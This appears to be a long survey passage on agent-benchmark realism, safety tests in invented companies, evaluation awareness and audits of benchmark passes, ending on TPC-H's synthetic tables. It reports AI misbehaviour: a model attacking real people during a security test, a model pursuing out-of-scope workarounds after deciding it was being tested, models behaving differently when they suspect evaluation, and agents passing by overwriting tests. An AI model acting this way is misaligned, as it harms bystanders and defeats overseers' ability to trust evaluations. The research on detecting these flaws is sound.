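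| Agent | Normal clutter | High clutter | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuMate | 85.48 | 83.81 | 1.67 |
| Hermes | 81.81 | 61.73 | 20.08 |
| Claude Code | 81.39 | 62.86 | 18.53 |
| OpenCode | 79.82 | 69.37 | 10.45 |
| OpenClaw | 58.21 | 48.72 | 9.49 |

Hermes fell from second place to fourth, so an evaluator choosing between Hermes and OpenCode would choose differently depending on how cluttered the test was. All the agents used the same model, so the differences between them come from the software around it, which controls how the model uses its tools.

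DuMate's small loss may mean that it handles clutter well, but the tasks came from its own platform, which may also have given it an advantage.

The experiment doesn't measure how much a sparse test inflates an agent's score, because its baseline is a real user's workspace with the user's own clutter, and the other conditions add to that. An evaluator would also need a bare version of each task that contained only the files it required. The drop in score from the bare version to the normal one would measure the inflation. Niu and colleagues also increased several kinds of distractor together, so their results don't separate the harm done by old versions of files from the harm done by corrupted files.

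A second controlled study, *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), varied the agent's list of tools instead of its files. It altered 199 short tool-use tests in 22 ways. Typos and rephrasings in the user's request or the tools' descriptions lowered accuracy by less than 5%. Misleading tool names or descriptions lowered it by roughly 40%. In those tests, the agent had to choose between similar tools, and the wrong one was made to look better, for example by being described as fast or cheap. Most of the 21 models were small, so current leading models may do better. These results fit the invoice example, where a near-duplicate does much more harm than product photos.

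### Counting what is in the environment

Test environments contain very different amounts of data. *Studying Without a Syllabus* (Samuel, Ursekar and colleagues, 2026) uses six benchmarks to study whether an agent does better if another program prepares the environment first. One benchmark, DABStep, has seven files, while another, BCP-G, has 100,195 documents.

AA-Briefcase, a private test of office work, has thousands of input files, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026). *超GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, lists some of what they contain. The table compares AA-Briefcase with benchmarks from earlier sections.

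| Benchmark | Contents |
|---|---|
| DABStep | 7 files |
| EmailBench | 65 emails, plus a calendar, contacts and to-do lists |
| SentinelBench | 260 emails, plus content for nine other applications |
| AA-Briefcase | More than 25,000 Slack messages and 3,500 emails, plus other files |
| BCP-G | 100,195 documents |
| MedAgentBench | 785,207 records for 100 patients |

These totals are only a rough measure of difficulty. MedAgentBench has about 7,850 records per patient, but an agent given the patient's number can ignore the other 99 patients, and if the task asks for potassium results, it can also ignore most of that patient's records. AA-Briefcase's total covers many tasks, and each task may require only a small part of the data.

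Samuel and colleagues' experiment gives a better idea of where searching is the problem. One of their methods summarises the documents, groups them by topic and builds a set of folders for the agent to navigate, without moving the original files or changing the tasks. On BCP-G, this raised Claude Haiku 4.5's average score from 0.197 to 0.471. Organising DABStep's seven files didn't help, and the score went from 0.353 to 0.324.

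DABStep was still hard. A different method, in which a stronger model explored the environment and left notes or scripts it considered useful, raised the DABStep score to 0.529. The difficulty seems to be processing the data correctly, which a small environment can test.

Some of the gain on BCP-G may not come from easier searching, because the summaries give the agent condensed information as well as showing it where to look. Samuel and colleagues also replaced the original benchmark's ranked search engine with ordinary command-line tools. The 100,195 documents would probably be less of an obstacle with a good search engine, so an evaluator should give the agent the search tool it will have in deployment.

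Labels such as "hard" or "crowded" don't specify how much data an environment contains, so counts are needed too. *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) generates easy, medium and hard initial states for its benchmark, RUT-Bench, by varying the number of entities, such as the doctors in an address book. This is a sensible way to control difficulty within one benchmark, but a "hard" address book could still be far smaller than a real clinic's. Likewise, DuMateBench's high level affects at most ten files, far fewer than a company's shared drive holds.

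### Where the clutter should come from

Adding files is an easy way to make a test harder, but it doesn't necessarily make the test realistic. Many agents, and perhaps many employees, would fail a task that required searching a folder of 40 nearly identical contracts with different prices. Few offices have such a folder, so a low score would mostly reflect the program that generated the contracts. A model can also detect a test from crude filler.

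For this reason, Hermes's 20-point loss does not predict how it would do at work. Its score in the normal condition is a closer guide, because the clutter there came from real users.

One improvement is to add only problems that occur in practice. Zhou and colleagues link each of their 22 alterations to a bug report from a widely used agent framework or to a published study. In one report, two servers offered tools with the same name and the agent software froze. The report is good evidence that duplicate names occur, but it doesn't show how often, so a test in which every task has a duplicate could be as unrepresentative as a test with none.

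Yang and colleagues did measure frequency, but of users' behaviour rather than of data. They had a language model classify a random sample of 1,000 English conversations between people and chatbots. In 22.6%, the user did something that complicates an agent's work, most often leaving out necessary information. Researchers have also begun to compare coding benchmarks with records of real coding sessions.

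An evaluator could do the same for files. The shop might take 200 past requests, repeat the search each one required, and count how many results could pass for the right document. Suppose 120 requests had one plausible candidate, 60 had two or three, and 20 had more. The test should then have roughly the same mix, and the evaluator should report scores for the three groups separately. In a single combined score, an agent that always takes the first result could get above 60% without ever comparing two documents. The evaluator can build the test from these counts without copying any customer's messages.

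The values in the records need as much attention as their number. The *Changelog* (2026) of a small benchmark project describes two environments with invented records of computing jobs. Both failed the project's realism checks because the jobs had uniform runtimes and none had finished. The developers added completed jobs with runtimes drawn from a lognormal distribution, in which most jobs are short and a few are very long. An agent looking for unusually long jobs can now find some. A team that runs a computing cluster could instead fit the distribution to its own job records.

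## Safety tests in invented companies: data that reveals the test

A safety test checks whether an agent holds back from something it could do, such as approving a payment the requester has no right to make. Unconvincing data can spoil such a test without making the task easier. An agent that recognizes the test from the data may refuse the payment for that reason, but still approve the same kind of payment in real use.

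### How the invented company works

In *DEPUTYBENCH*, Zhao and Lin (2026) test office agents in fictional companies. In November 2026, they ran 12 models on 375 versions of 79 tasks. In each task, the agent must work out from the company's records whether the person requesting an action has permission for it.

Every version starts its own company on five to seven containers, isolated software environments that act like separate computers. The containers hold records, mail and, depending on the task, services for finance, staff accounts or customer data. The agent's own machine has months of command history, notes and consistent file dates. Unlike MedAgentBench's stub, the services save what the agent does. Each company is deliberately missing one control. For example, its finance service might not check an approver's limit, so a forbidden payment goes through and a separate audit service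 records the violation.

In one task, a supervisor asks the agent to approve a payment of 86,400. The standing limit is 100,000, but a notice elsewhere in the records lowers it to 50,000. If the notice is already in force, the agent should not approve the payment. In the twin version, the notice takes effect later, so the agent should approve it. Pairing tasks this way is the remedy suggested for τ-bench's refusal tasks.

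Zhao and Lin report three scores. Safety, the share of suspicious runs without a forbidden action, was 88.0% across all models. Completion, the share of legitimate runs in which the agent finished the job without doing harm, was 90.4%. Paired success, which requires both, was 79.1%. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.1% on safety but left 15.8% of the legitimate tasks unfinished.

*Beyond Goodhart's Law* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents MAC-Bench, which evaluates an agent's whole process as well as its result. The benchmark generates an organization's databases, services and files for each run, then audits every step. An agent that delivers the right salary report can still break a rule, for instance by skipping encryption. The benchmark also adds pressure, such as an urgent order from a supposed chief executive.

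### What is real in other safety tests

Zhao and Lin compared DeputyBench's environment with those of 17 other safety tests. Six of the 17 simulate their tools inside a single program, and Zhao and Lin list nothing as real in four of those, including AgentDojo. Most of the other 11 run working software, such as a desktop with office applications or a self-hosted chat service. LivePI goes furthest, with live mail, chat, web and wallet accounts that the testers control. The comparison is rough because most entries are based on abstracts and project descriptions.

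It also covers the software more than the data inside it. A mail server, whether real or simulated, can hold believable messages or crude placeholders.

In DeputyBench, each original task has its own company, with its own domains and system names. Before the test can run, a program also searches the agent's machine for words such as "benchmark", "sandbox" and "mock". It reported nine findings in the first build and stopped it.

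### Safe data and believable data

Zhao and Lin made DeputyBench's account numbers fail the Luhn check, a checksum that payment cards use to catch typing errors. The check doubles every second digit, starting from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. A number is valid if the total is divisible by 10. For example, 5173 passes because its total is 3 + 5 + 1 + 1 = 10, while 5172 fails because its total is 9.

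A number that fails the checksum cannot belong to a valid payment card, so no cardholder is harmed if an agent leaks it or tries to charge it. But these numbers can also reveal the test. Nearly all the numbers in a genuine list of cards would pass, so a list in which every number fails is either damaged or invented. Failures are weaker evidence for bank account numbers that don't use this checksum, because about nine in ten would fail anyway, and ten in a row would fail by chance about 35% of the time.

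Domains present a similar choice. Some, such as example.com, are permanently reserved for documentation, which makes them safe but easy to recognize. Zhao and Lin instead chose domains that nobody had registered when they wrote the tasks. These look more like real companies' domains, but anyone could later register one and receive mail sent to it. An agent with Internet access could also look the company up and find nothing.

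DeputyBench reduces this conflict by putting most of the protection in the network. Its containers can't reach the Internet, and its mail service stores messages without sending them, so the card numbers could safely pass the checksum during a run. Publishing the data would still be risky, since some of the numbers might match real cards. Isolation can also hint that the run is a test if the agent expects a working Internet connection.

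An incident in July 2026 shows why evaluators need such barriers. During a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated.

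### How often models suspect a test

Models can voice suspicion that they are being tested without artificial data having caused it, and without it changing what they do. There is plenty of direct evidence that models voice this suspicion, but the rates vary enormously with the test and with what the evaluator counts.

The highest recent figure is for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-deployment tests, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This figure doesn't show how often the model concluded that it was being evaluated.

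Anthropic's November 2026 system card for the same model reports a different measure. An investigator reviewed transcripts from an automated behavioural audit, using tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or more, meaning that the readings linked the model's belief that it was being tested to a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives comparable figures for earlier models of 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

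The table also lists three other sources. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether older models would sabotage AI safety research. *SayDo* (2026) tests models that control robots, either with a single reply or step by step with feedback.

| Setting | Model | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI pre-deployment test | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Model considers whether it is in an evaluation | 96% of runs |
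| Anthropic's behavioural audit | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Internal readings link belief in a test to a choice | 43% of transcripts |
| Sabotage tests, with reasoning on | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Model mentions a possible test | 36.3% |
| Sabotage tests, with reasoning on | Claude Opus 4.5 Preview | Model mentions a possible test | 17.1% |
| Hazardous robot tasks, single reply | Several, mostly DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Visible reasoning suggests suspicion | 19% of episodes |
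| Hazardous robot tasks, step by step | Several, mostly DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Visible reasoning suggests suspicion | 6% of episodes |
| DeputyBench | 12 models | Agent's messages suggest a test | 0 or 1 of 13,326 runs |

In DeputyBench, a language-model judge flagged no runs and a keyword search flagged one, in which Seed 2.1 Turbo called the eight rows of a table "sample/test data". This near-zero rate doesn't show that the models believed the companies were real, because Zhao and Lin searched the agents' messages and requests for verification, while several of the other figures are based on reasoning or internal activity. Nothing suggests that any agent computed a checksum.

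Models don't always voice their suspicions, as Anthropic reported for Mythos 5. Voiced suspicion can also rise for unrelated reasons. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model made about 30% more such comments than Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and new ways of wording them.

In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of US models within months.

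### Does artificial data cause the suspicion?

Souly and colleagues found experimental evidence that a more realistic environment lowers suspicion. They started from Petri, a tool in which one language model plays the users and writes the tool responses for the model under test. Without enough guidance, this language model can invent suspiciously convenient tools and return obviously fake results. They built a second version that imitates Claude Code, a real coding agent, including its tools and how it handles requests.

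Both versions used the same sabotage scenarios, and every model in the comparison voiced suspicion significantly less often in the more realistic version than in original Petri. When Sonnet 4.5 saw a run from each version and had to pick the one more likely to be a test, it picked the original Petri run 74% of the time.

The researchers also took records of AISI staff using Claude Code, summarized the tasks and ran them in the realistic version. Most models did worse than chance at telling the simulated runs from the real ones, and the best was right 62% of the time. But every model still judged the sabotage runs more test-like than real use. Better files and tool responses can't remove suspicion that comes from the task itself, which in some of these runs was, for example, to help reduce another model's self-preservation.

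Souly and colleagues argue that a model's suspicion that it is being tested may not matter if the same tasks occur in deployment, because the model would be suspicious there too. This argument works only if the mix of tasks is similar in testing and deployment, and few real users ask an agent to do what the most worrying safety tests require.

Another limit is that the experiment changed the instructions, tools and simulated responses together, so it doesn't show how much is due to placeholder data such as an odd account number or a mailbox with few messages. In the robot tests, the models rarely mentioned that the environment was simulated, even though the camera images are not photorealistic. This suggests that models don't comment on some artificial features.

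In one run from *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), which recreates a security incident, the model GLM 5.2 needed a file, but the relay for fetching it was broken. The model reasoned that a working system would have returned the file and concluded that it was in a benchmark.

### Does suspicion change behaviour?

That conclusion made GLM 5.2 behave worse. Because it believed it was in a constructed test of its abilities, it tried creative workarounds outside the scope of its task. Recognizing a test can therefore make an agent look less safe or safer, depending on what it thinks the test rewards.

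The robot results show the opposite pattern on average. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. The two other open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when suspicious. If suspicion caused the whole difference, and DeepSeek were suspicious in 40% of test runs but never in deployment, the measured unsafe rate would be 33% and the true rate 39%.

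These figures show only a correlation. Some scenarios may be so obviously dangerous that they make a model both suspect a test and act cautiously. Or a model that reasons more carefully may notice both the danger and the test. In one episode, the model first thought that the correct response might be to refuse, then decided that the evaluation probably required it to pour the liquid, and poured it.

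A model's stated beliefs don't reliably predict its actions. In Järviniemi and colleagues' simulations, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Some evaluators discard runs in which the agent suspects a test. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) used language models to check every environment for clues that could reveal the test, then discarded any run in which the agent's private notes showed awareness of one. The paper calls this conservative but not foolproof, since an agent may suspect a test without writing it down. Discarding runs can also distort the sample. If agents are most suspicious of the most dangerous requests, the remaining runs will include too few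 of those requests.

*Instrumental Choices* (2026), which measures whether agents pursue risky means to their goals, reports that earlier research found that models can behave differently when they are aware of a test. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced awareness of being tested much more than earlier models, but that the effects on behaviour had so far been modest. For Mythos 5.2, cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect. The 43% score reflects a judge's view that suspicion shaped a choice. It doesn't show what the model would have done otherwise, so it doesn't provide that estimate.

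Souly and colleagues' comparison doesn't settle the question either. They found no sabotage by any of the four models in their realistic version, so there was no harmful behaviour that realism could have increased or reduced.

DeputyBench would suit an experiment that measured recognition and behaviour together. Zhao and Lin rewrote names, identifiers and other irrelevant details in 28 tasks, which changed average paired success by only one percentage point, but both versions were about equally realistic. An evaluator could instead keep the request, tools and permissions the same, but use reserved domains, failing card numbers and repetitive filler in one version and believable values in the other.

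The twins would help interpret the results. If suspicion makes a model cautious about everything, the crude version should raise its safety score and lower its completion score. If the model uses the clues to work out what the test rewards, it may make fewer forbidden payments and still complete the legitimate ones, which would raise paired success.

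## Benchmark audits: which faults they find and which they miss

In a benchmark audit, people or language models check each task for faults, ideally before anyone relies on the scores. Recent audits have found thousands of faulty tasks, but most of those audits looked mainly for faults that would make a good agent fail. Tasks that are too easy are harder to notice because there is no failure to investigate when an agent passes.

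### A checklist for developers

Zhu and colleagues discovered τ-bench's null-agent problem as part of a wider project. They studied 17 widely used agent benchmarks, along with earlier reports of faults, and wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist.

Its first part, on task validity, covers questions such as whether old data is cleared between tasks, whether the agent can access the answers, and whether a program exists that solves each task. The second part, on outcome validity, depends on the type of grader. If the grader compares database states, the target state should be complex enough that a trivial change won't produce it. If the grader searches a reply for certain text, an agent shouldn't be able to pass by listing every possible answer. Under the third part, on reporting, developers should disclose weaknesses, estimate their effect and compare results with suitable baselines.

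Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. Some flaws inflated scores and others lowered them. An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming work, by overwriting the test files. On OSWorld, which tests agents on desktop computers, 13 of 46 browser tasks had stopped working because websites had changed, and this lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 percentage points.

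They also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security holes in web applications. In one kind of attack, the agent makes a database pause whenever a guess about its contents is right, then infers the contents from the delays. The grader only checked whether the pause command appeared in the database's log, which can happen without the command running. Fixing this check cut the overestimate of agents' performance by about 33 percentage points.

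The second repair began with suspiciously consistent passes in trial runs. Agents were supposed to make a web application contact a forbidden server, but they could contact the server themselves without attacking the application. Blocking that route lowered success rates by 10%.

### Auditing with a language model

Checking a benchmark by hand takes experts a long time. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto Benchmark Audit, a system that uses two AI agents to do this work. The first, the evidence collector, downloads a benchmark and writes a program that puts every task into the same format, with its instruction, reference answer and the locations of its tests and other files. The second, the auditor, reads those files and reports problems with the instruction, the environment or the evaluation. For each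 problem, it cites the supporting files and suggests a fix.

In static mode, the auditor sees only the task's definition. In trajectory mode, it also reads recorded agent runs and their test results. It rates each problem on a three-point scale:

- 0 means there is no issue, even if the task is hard.
- 1 is a minor issue, such as a gap in the instruction that a competent developer could fill with some work.
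- 2 is a major issue, such as contradictory instructions or missing information that expertise can't supply.

Wang and colleagues ran the static audit on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 as the auditor. It reported major issues in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. The rate of major issues was 20.6% for agentic benchmarks, 42.2% for safety benchmarks and 13.2% for mathematics. It reported major issues in 44 of Toolathlon's 108 tasks and minor ones in 47 more. This is another reason not to attribute Toolathlon's low scores to its fuller environments alone.

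The best check on these findings comes from Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Its maintainers had proposed repairs to 22 tasks without seeing the audit, and Wang and colleagues identified 21 separate issues that those repairs addressed. A trajectory audit found 14 of them (66.7% recall), or 17 (81.0%) counting partial matches. Of the audit's 24 findings on the repaired tasks, 58.3% matched a repair exactly and 70.8% matched at least partly. These last two figures may understate the audit's precision, since the maintainers may have missed real problems.

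Wang and colleagues also reviewed 56 major findings from the static audit by hand. They judged 73% correct, or 91% counting partial matches, so the true share of tasks with major issues may be somewhat below 25.7%.

A simpler system, BenchGuard, gives a language model a task's instruction, reference solution, grader and environment in a single prompt and asks it to find contradictions. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that BenchGuard found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific data analysis, and that the benchmark's authors confirmed all 12. In one task, the instruction named a file of heart recordings sampled 1,000 times a second, but the reference solution read one sampled 100 times a second.

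On 50 bioinformatics tasks from the benchmark BIXBench, BenchGuard exactly matched 83.3% of the issues that experts had identified when it combined the findings of five models. When it used only Claude Opus 4.6, it exactly matched 54.2%, compared with 62.5% for Auto Benchmark Audit using the same model. The five-model audit cost less than $15, or 30 cents a task, while Auto Benchmark Audit costs about 60 cents a task with one model. Both prices are small compared with the cost of running most agent benchmarks.

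### Can these audits find tasks that are too easy?

Wang and colleagues describe their highest severity level as covering issues that make a task unsolvable. The auditor's full instructions for that level are broader and include tests that accept trivially wrong solutions. But its ratings are guided by whether five competent developers, given only the prompt, would mostly produce solutions that the tests reject.

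That question can't reveal the fault in a mailbox that holds only Dana's message, because all five developers would find the message, answer it and pass. To find the fault, the auditor would have to ask whether someone careless, or someone who never looked at the data, would also pass.

The effect on scores also suggests that the audit mostly finds tasks that are too hard to pass. Suppose an agent's score is s, the evaluator removes a share f of the tasks, and the agent had passed a share p of those. The score then changes by

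f × (s − p) / (1 − f)

Removing flagged tasks raises an agent's average score only if the agent did worse on those tasks than on the whole benchmark. When Wang and colleagues removed flagged tasks from five benchmarks, average scores rose on all five, including by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.

Some flagged tasks may still be too easy, since agents had passed a fair number of them. Wang and colleagues use these passes to show that the auditor doesn't simply flag whatever agents fail. But a pass doesn't necessarily mean a flagged task is too easy, because an agent can earn it, for instance by guessing correctly what a vague instruction meant.

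Fixing only one kind of fault can turn an underestimate of an agent's ability into an overestimate. In a benchmark of 100 tasks, for example, 80 might be sound, 10 impossible and 10 so easy that every agent passes. An agent that passes 60 of the sound tasks scores 75% on those but 70% overall. If an audit removes only the impossible tasks, the agent's overall score rises to 70/90, or 78%.

Of the 21 issues in Terminal-Bench 2, the static audit missed the clearest example of an undeserved pass, a task about repairing a code repository in which files left over from setup allowed agents to cheat. It also reported no major issues in τ²-bench's 114 telecom tasks, although Bellibatlu and colleagues later found that a tool there adds data to suspended phone lines. An auditor that compares a task's instruction with its tests has little reason to try out the tools.

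Some audits can't find undeserved passes because they examine only failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 runs that graders had scored as failures, drawn from five benchmarks. In 16 runs the agent had succeeded, and in seven the task was broken, so 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a simulated computer that had no battery.

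Dong and colleagues state that they can't tell from their sample how many passes were wrong, which matters when comparing graders. They found no wrong verdicts among 24 failures on WorkArena, a test of agents using office software, but a grader that passed incorrect work could produce the same result.

### Auditing the passes

Passes on coding benchmarks are convenient to audit because the auditor can run the agent's finished program on new tests. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) did this for the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. In each task, the agent writes a patch for a real software project, and the grader runs tests taken mostly from the project itself.

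One task shows how uniform test data lets a wrong patch pass. The agent had to change how Django, a framework for building websites, hands a database password to another program. That program accepts only text, so the patch had to convert a numerical password first. The original test used the password "secret", which is already text, so twenty-five patches without the conversion passed.

SWE-ABS strengthens the tests in two stages:

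1. **Cover the relevant code.** A language model writes new tests from the problem description and the reference patch. A program then finds the lines that affect the patched code or depend on it, and the model writes further tests for any lines the tests don't run. It also loosens tests that demand incidental details of the reference patch.
2. **Plant wrong patches.** The model writes plausible but faulty versions of the reference patch that pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each version is really wrong. If a wrong version still passes, SWE-ABS adds a test that rejects it, and if a correct version fails, it loosens the test responsible.

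This is a form of mutation testing in which a language model chooses the errors. Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 251 of the 500 tasks, and the second stage accounted for 53 of those. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 patches that had passed the old tests. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

They repeated the procedure on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and strengthened the tests for 97 of them (64.7%). The best agent scored only 45.9% there, so a benchmark can have weak tests even when agents fail most of its tasks.

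Unlike SWE-ABS, which writes its tests before examining any agent's work, *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks each passing run for faults in that particular solution. A language model lists the requirements in the task's instruction and compares the agent's code with the list. For each suspected violation, the model writes a test that must fail on the agent's code and pass on the reference solution. A second model then decides whether the instruction really requires the tested behaviour. If so, TestJack rejects the run.

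TestJack also runs the original tests on an untouched copy of the project. Any test that passes there reveals nothing about the agent's work.

Yao and colleagues applied the method to 4,487 passing runs by recent models and rejected 1,545 of them, or 34.4%.

| Benchmark | Passing runs | Rejected | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |
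| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SkillsBench (13 tasks) | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% | 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon (2 tasks) | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% | 16.5% |

DeepSWE's high rate is surprising because its developers wrote the tests by hand to avoid the weak tests that other benchmarks inherit from software projects.

One rejected run from SWE-bench Pro had passed its original test because the fixture held too few records. The task concerned Open Library, an online book catalogue where readers can attach notes to books. When notes move from one catalogue entry to another, some may conflict with notes already there. The software has to keep those notes and count them as failures. The fixture had one conflicting note, so the right count was 1, which the agent's code always returned. The code also abandoned the whole move after any conflict,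 but the test couldn't detect this because there was no second note to move. TestJack's new tests included one case with several conflicts and another with both conflicting and movable notes. The agent's code failed both.

### Was the rejected work really wrong?

A stricter test can also reject correct work. Yu and colleagues sampled 100 of the rejected patches and classed 46% as faulty logic, 29% as incomplete fixes, 13% as mistakes about data types and 12% as mishandled edge cases. Agreement between raters was fair (a Cohen's kappa of 0.67, where 1 is perfect). These four categories cover the whole sample, and none is for correct patches that the new tests wrongly rejected. The analysis is therefore better evidence of what kinds of errors the tests catch than of how often the tests are right.

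A test can be unfair even if the reference solution passes it, because a reference solution includes choices that the instruction leaves open. In one DeepSWE task, the agent had to add a flag showing whether a text window was following its newest entries. The instruction didn't say what the flag should be when automatic scrolling was off. A new test required the reference solution's choice, and all 30 audited runs failed it because the agents had read the instruction in the other reasonable way.

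If the instruction doesn't state a requirement and most models skip it, TestJack counts this as a fault in the instruction and doesn't reject the run for it. Under this rule, 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks had unclear instructions. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that models might also skip a clear requirement, since training that rewards passing tests gives no credit for untested behaviour.

A reproducible failing test is stronger evidence than a model's opinion, but a model still decides whether the test's requirement is real. If both of TestJack's models misread the instruction the same way the reference solution's author did, a good run gets rejected. TestJack also discards any test that the reference solution fails, so it can't find a requirement that the reference solution violates.

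Estimates of how many passes are wrong therefore vary with the method. A cheaper version of TestJack audits a few runs per task and applies the resulting tests to the rest. It found 72.4% of the full audit's rejections at 15.4% of the cost, but the full audit rejected only 49.2% of the runs that the cheaper version rejected. It rejected 50.4% of those that SWE-ABS rejected on the same benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, TestJack rejected 7.6% of passing runs and SWE-ABS rejected 19.8%. They examined different agents, so these two rates aren't directly comparable, but the gap is a reason to treat the higher one with caution.

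### Reading runs that passed

An email agent leaves no program to test again, so someone has to read what it did. The reviewer should sample both passes and failures. If P runs passed and F failed, and the samples suggest that a share a of the passes and a share b of the failures are wrong, then

corrected number of successes = P × (1 − a) + F × b

Suppose 120 of 200 runs passed, and a reviewer finds that 20% of the sampled passes and 10% of the sampled failures were graded incorrectly. Applying those rates to all 200 runs gives an estimated 96 + 8 = 104 true passes, so the score falls from 60% to 52%. A reviewer who read only the failures would have raised it to 64%.

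A useful question for each passing run is whether the agent opened the records on which the answer depends. Suppose customers ask the online shop whether they can still return a product, which depends on the delivery date in the order record. The agent passes 30 of 40 such tasks. A program searches the logs and finds that the agent opened the right order before replying in 21 of the 30 runs. The reviewer reads the other nine:

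- In four, the agent said yes without checking. It was right because every order in the test was recent.
- In three, the list of search results already showed the delivery date, so the agent didn't need to open the order.
- In two, the product was faulty, and the shop accepts faulty products at any time.

Only the first four passes are undeserved. They reveal a fault in the data, which the evaluator can fix by adding older orders. The other five are false alarms, because the check wrongly flags runs where the agent can get the information another way or where the answer doesn't depend on the record. Failing all nine runs automatically would be a mistake.

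Opening the order doesn't prove that the agent used the date, either. As with τ-bench's refusal tasks, the evaluator can check whether it did by pairing each task with one where the delivery date is older and the right answer is therefore no.

Language models can do some of this reading. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) built scanners that search transcripts for signs of a faulty benchmark, and compared the results with human labels. The scanners found verified problems in five widely used benchmarks, including some that a person reading random transcripts would probably have missed. The scanners also missed some problems, and their accuracy varied considerably with the benchmark, the type of fault and the model used.

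## TPC-H: synthetic tables that are easier than real ones

An audit can check every task in a benchmark and still miss a problem with how the data was generated, as with TPC-H, a standard speed test for databases. Its tables are large, so it avoids the thin data that lets wrong text-to-SQL queries pass. But its generator spreads values evenly and treats columns as unrelated, which is what databases assume when they plan queries.

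### How a database plans a query

An SQL query describes the rows the user wants but not how to find them. Suppose the online shop asks which Norwegian customers bought a kettle in May. The database could go through its Norwegian customers and look up their orders, or go through May's kettle orders and look up the customers. Both give the same answer, but if the shop has 200,000 Norwegian customers and sold 30 kettles in May, the second is much faster.

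A join combines rows from two tables. A database's query optimizer chooses the order of the joins and the method for each one. To choose well, it needs the number of rows each step will return, called the step's cardinality. Finding the exact number would mean running the step, so the optimizer estimates it from stored statistics, such as how many different values a column contains.

PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, relies on three assumptions:

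- **Uniformity.** Apart from the most common values, every value in a column appears equally often.
- **Independence.** Conditions on different columns are unrelated, so the optimizer can multiply their shares.
- **Inclusion.** When a query joins two tables, every value in the column with fewer different values has a match in the other.

Independence is easy to break. Suppose a table lists 1,000 cars, of which 10% are Hondas and 5% are Accords. For a query that asks for Honda Accords, the optimizer estimates

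1,000 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 5 rows

But Honda makes every Accord, so the query returns 50 rows.

An error like this can lead to a bad plan. If the optimizer estimates five rows, it may choose a nested-loop join, which compares every row on one side with every row on the other. If the other table has a million rows, the join takes 50 million comparisons instead of 5 million. A hash join would have read each table roughly once. Errors can also multiply, so if a query contains three such pairs of conditions, the estimate can be too low by a factor of 1,000.

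Suppose instead that a program generates the table and draws each car's make and model separately. About five of the 1,000 cars will be Honda Accords, and the other 45 Accords will be listed as Toyotas, Fords and so on. The estimate of five is now about right. Anyone who read the rows would notice the Toyota Accords, but a speed test only measures how long the queries take.

### What TPC-H contains

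TPC-H imitates the records of a wholesale supplier and has 22 queries. The related TPC-DS imitates a large retailer and has 99. *Finding Performance Issues in Database Systems by Exploiting Dormant Code Paths* (2026) still uses both as standard workloads, and *Bespoke OLAP* (2026) describes TPC-H as a leading industrial benchmark that developers have heavily optimized their databases for.

The generator can produce tables of almost any size, and it uses simple distributions so that queries behave the same way as the tables grow. For example, each order contains between one and seven items, with every number equally likely. An optimizer that assumes the average of four items per order will expect 400 items in 100 orders, and the actual total will usually be within about 40 of that, whichever orders the query selects. In a real shop, most customers might buy one item while a few resellers buy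 thousands, so an estimate based on the average would be far too low for a query about the resellers.

### The same optimizers on real film data

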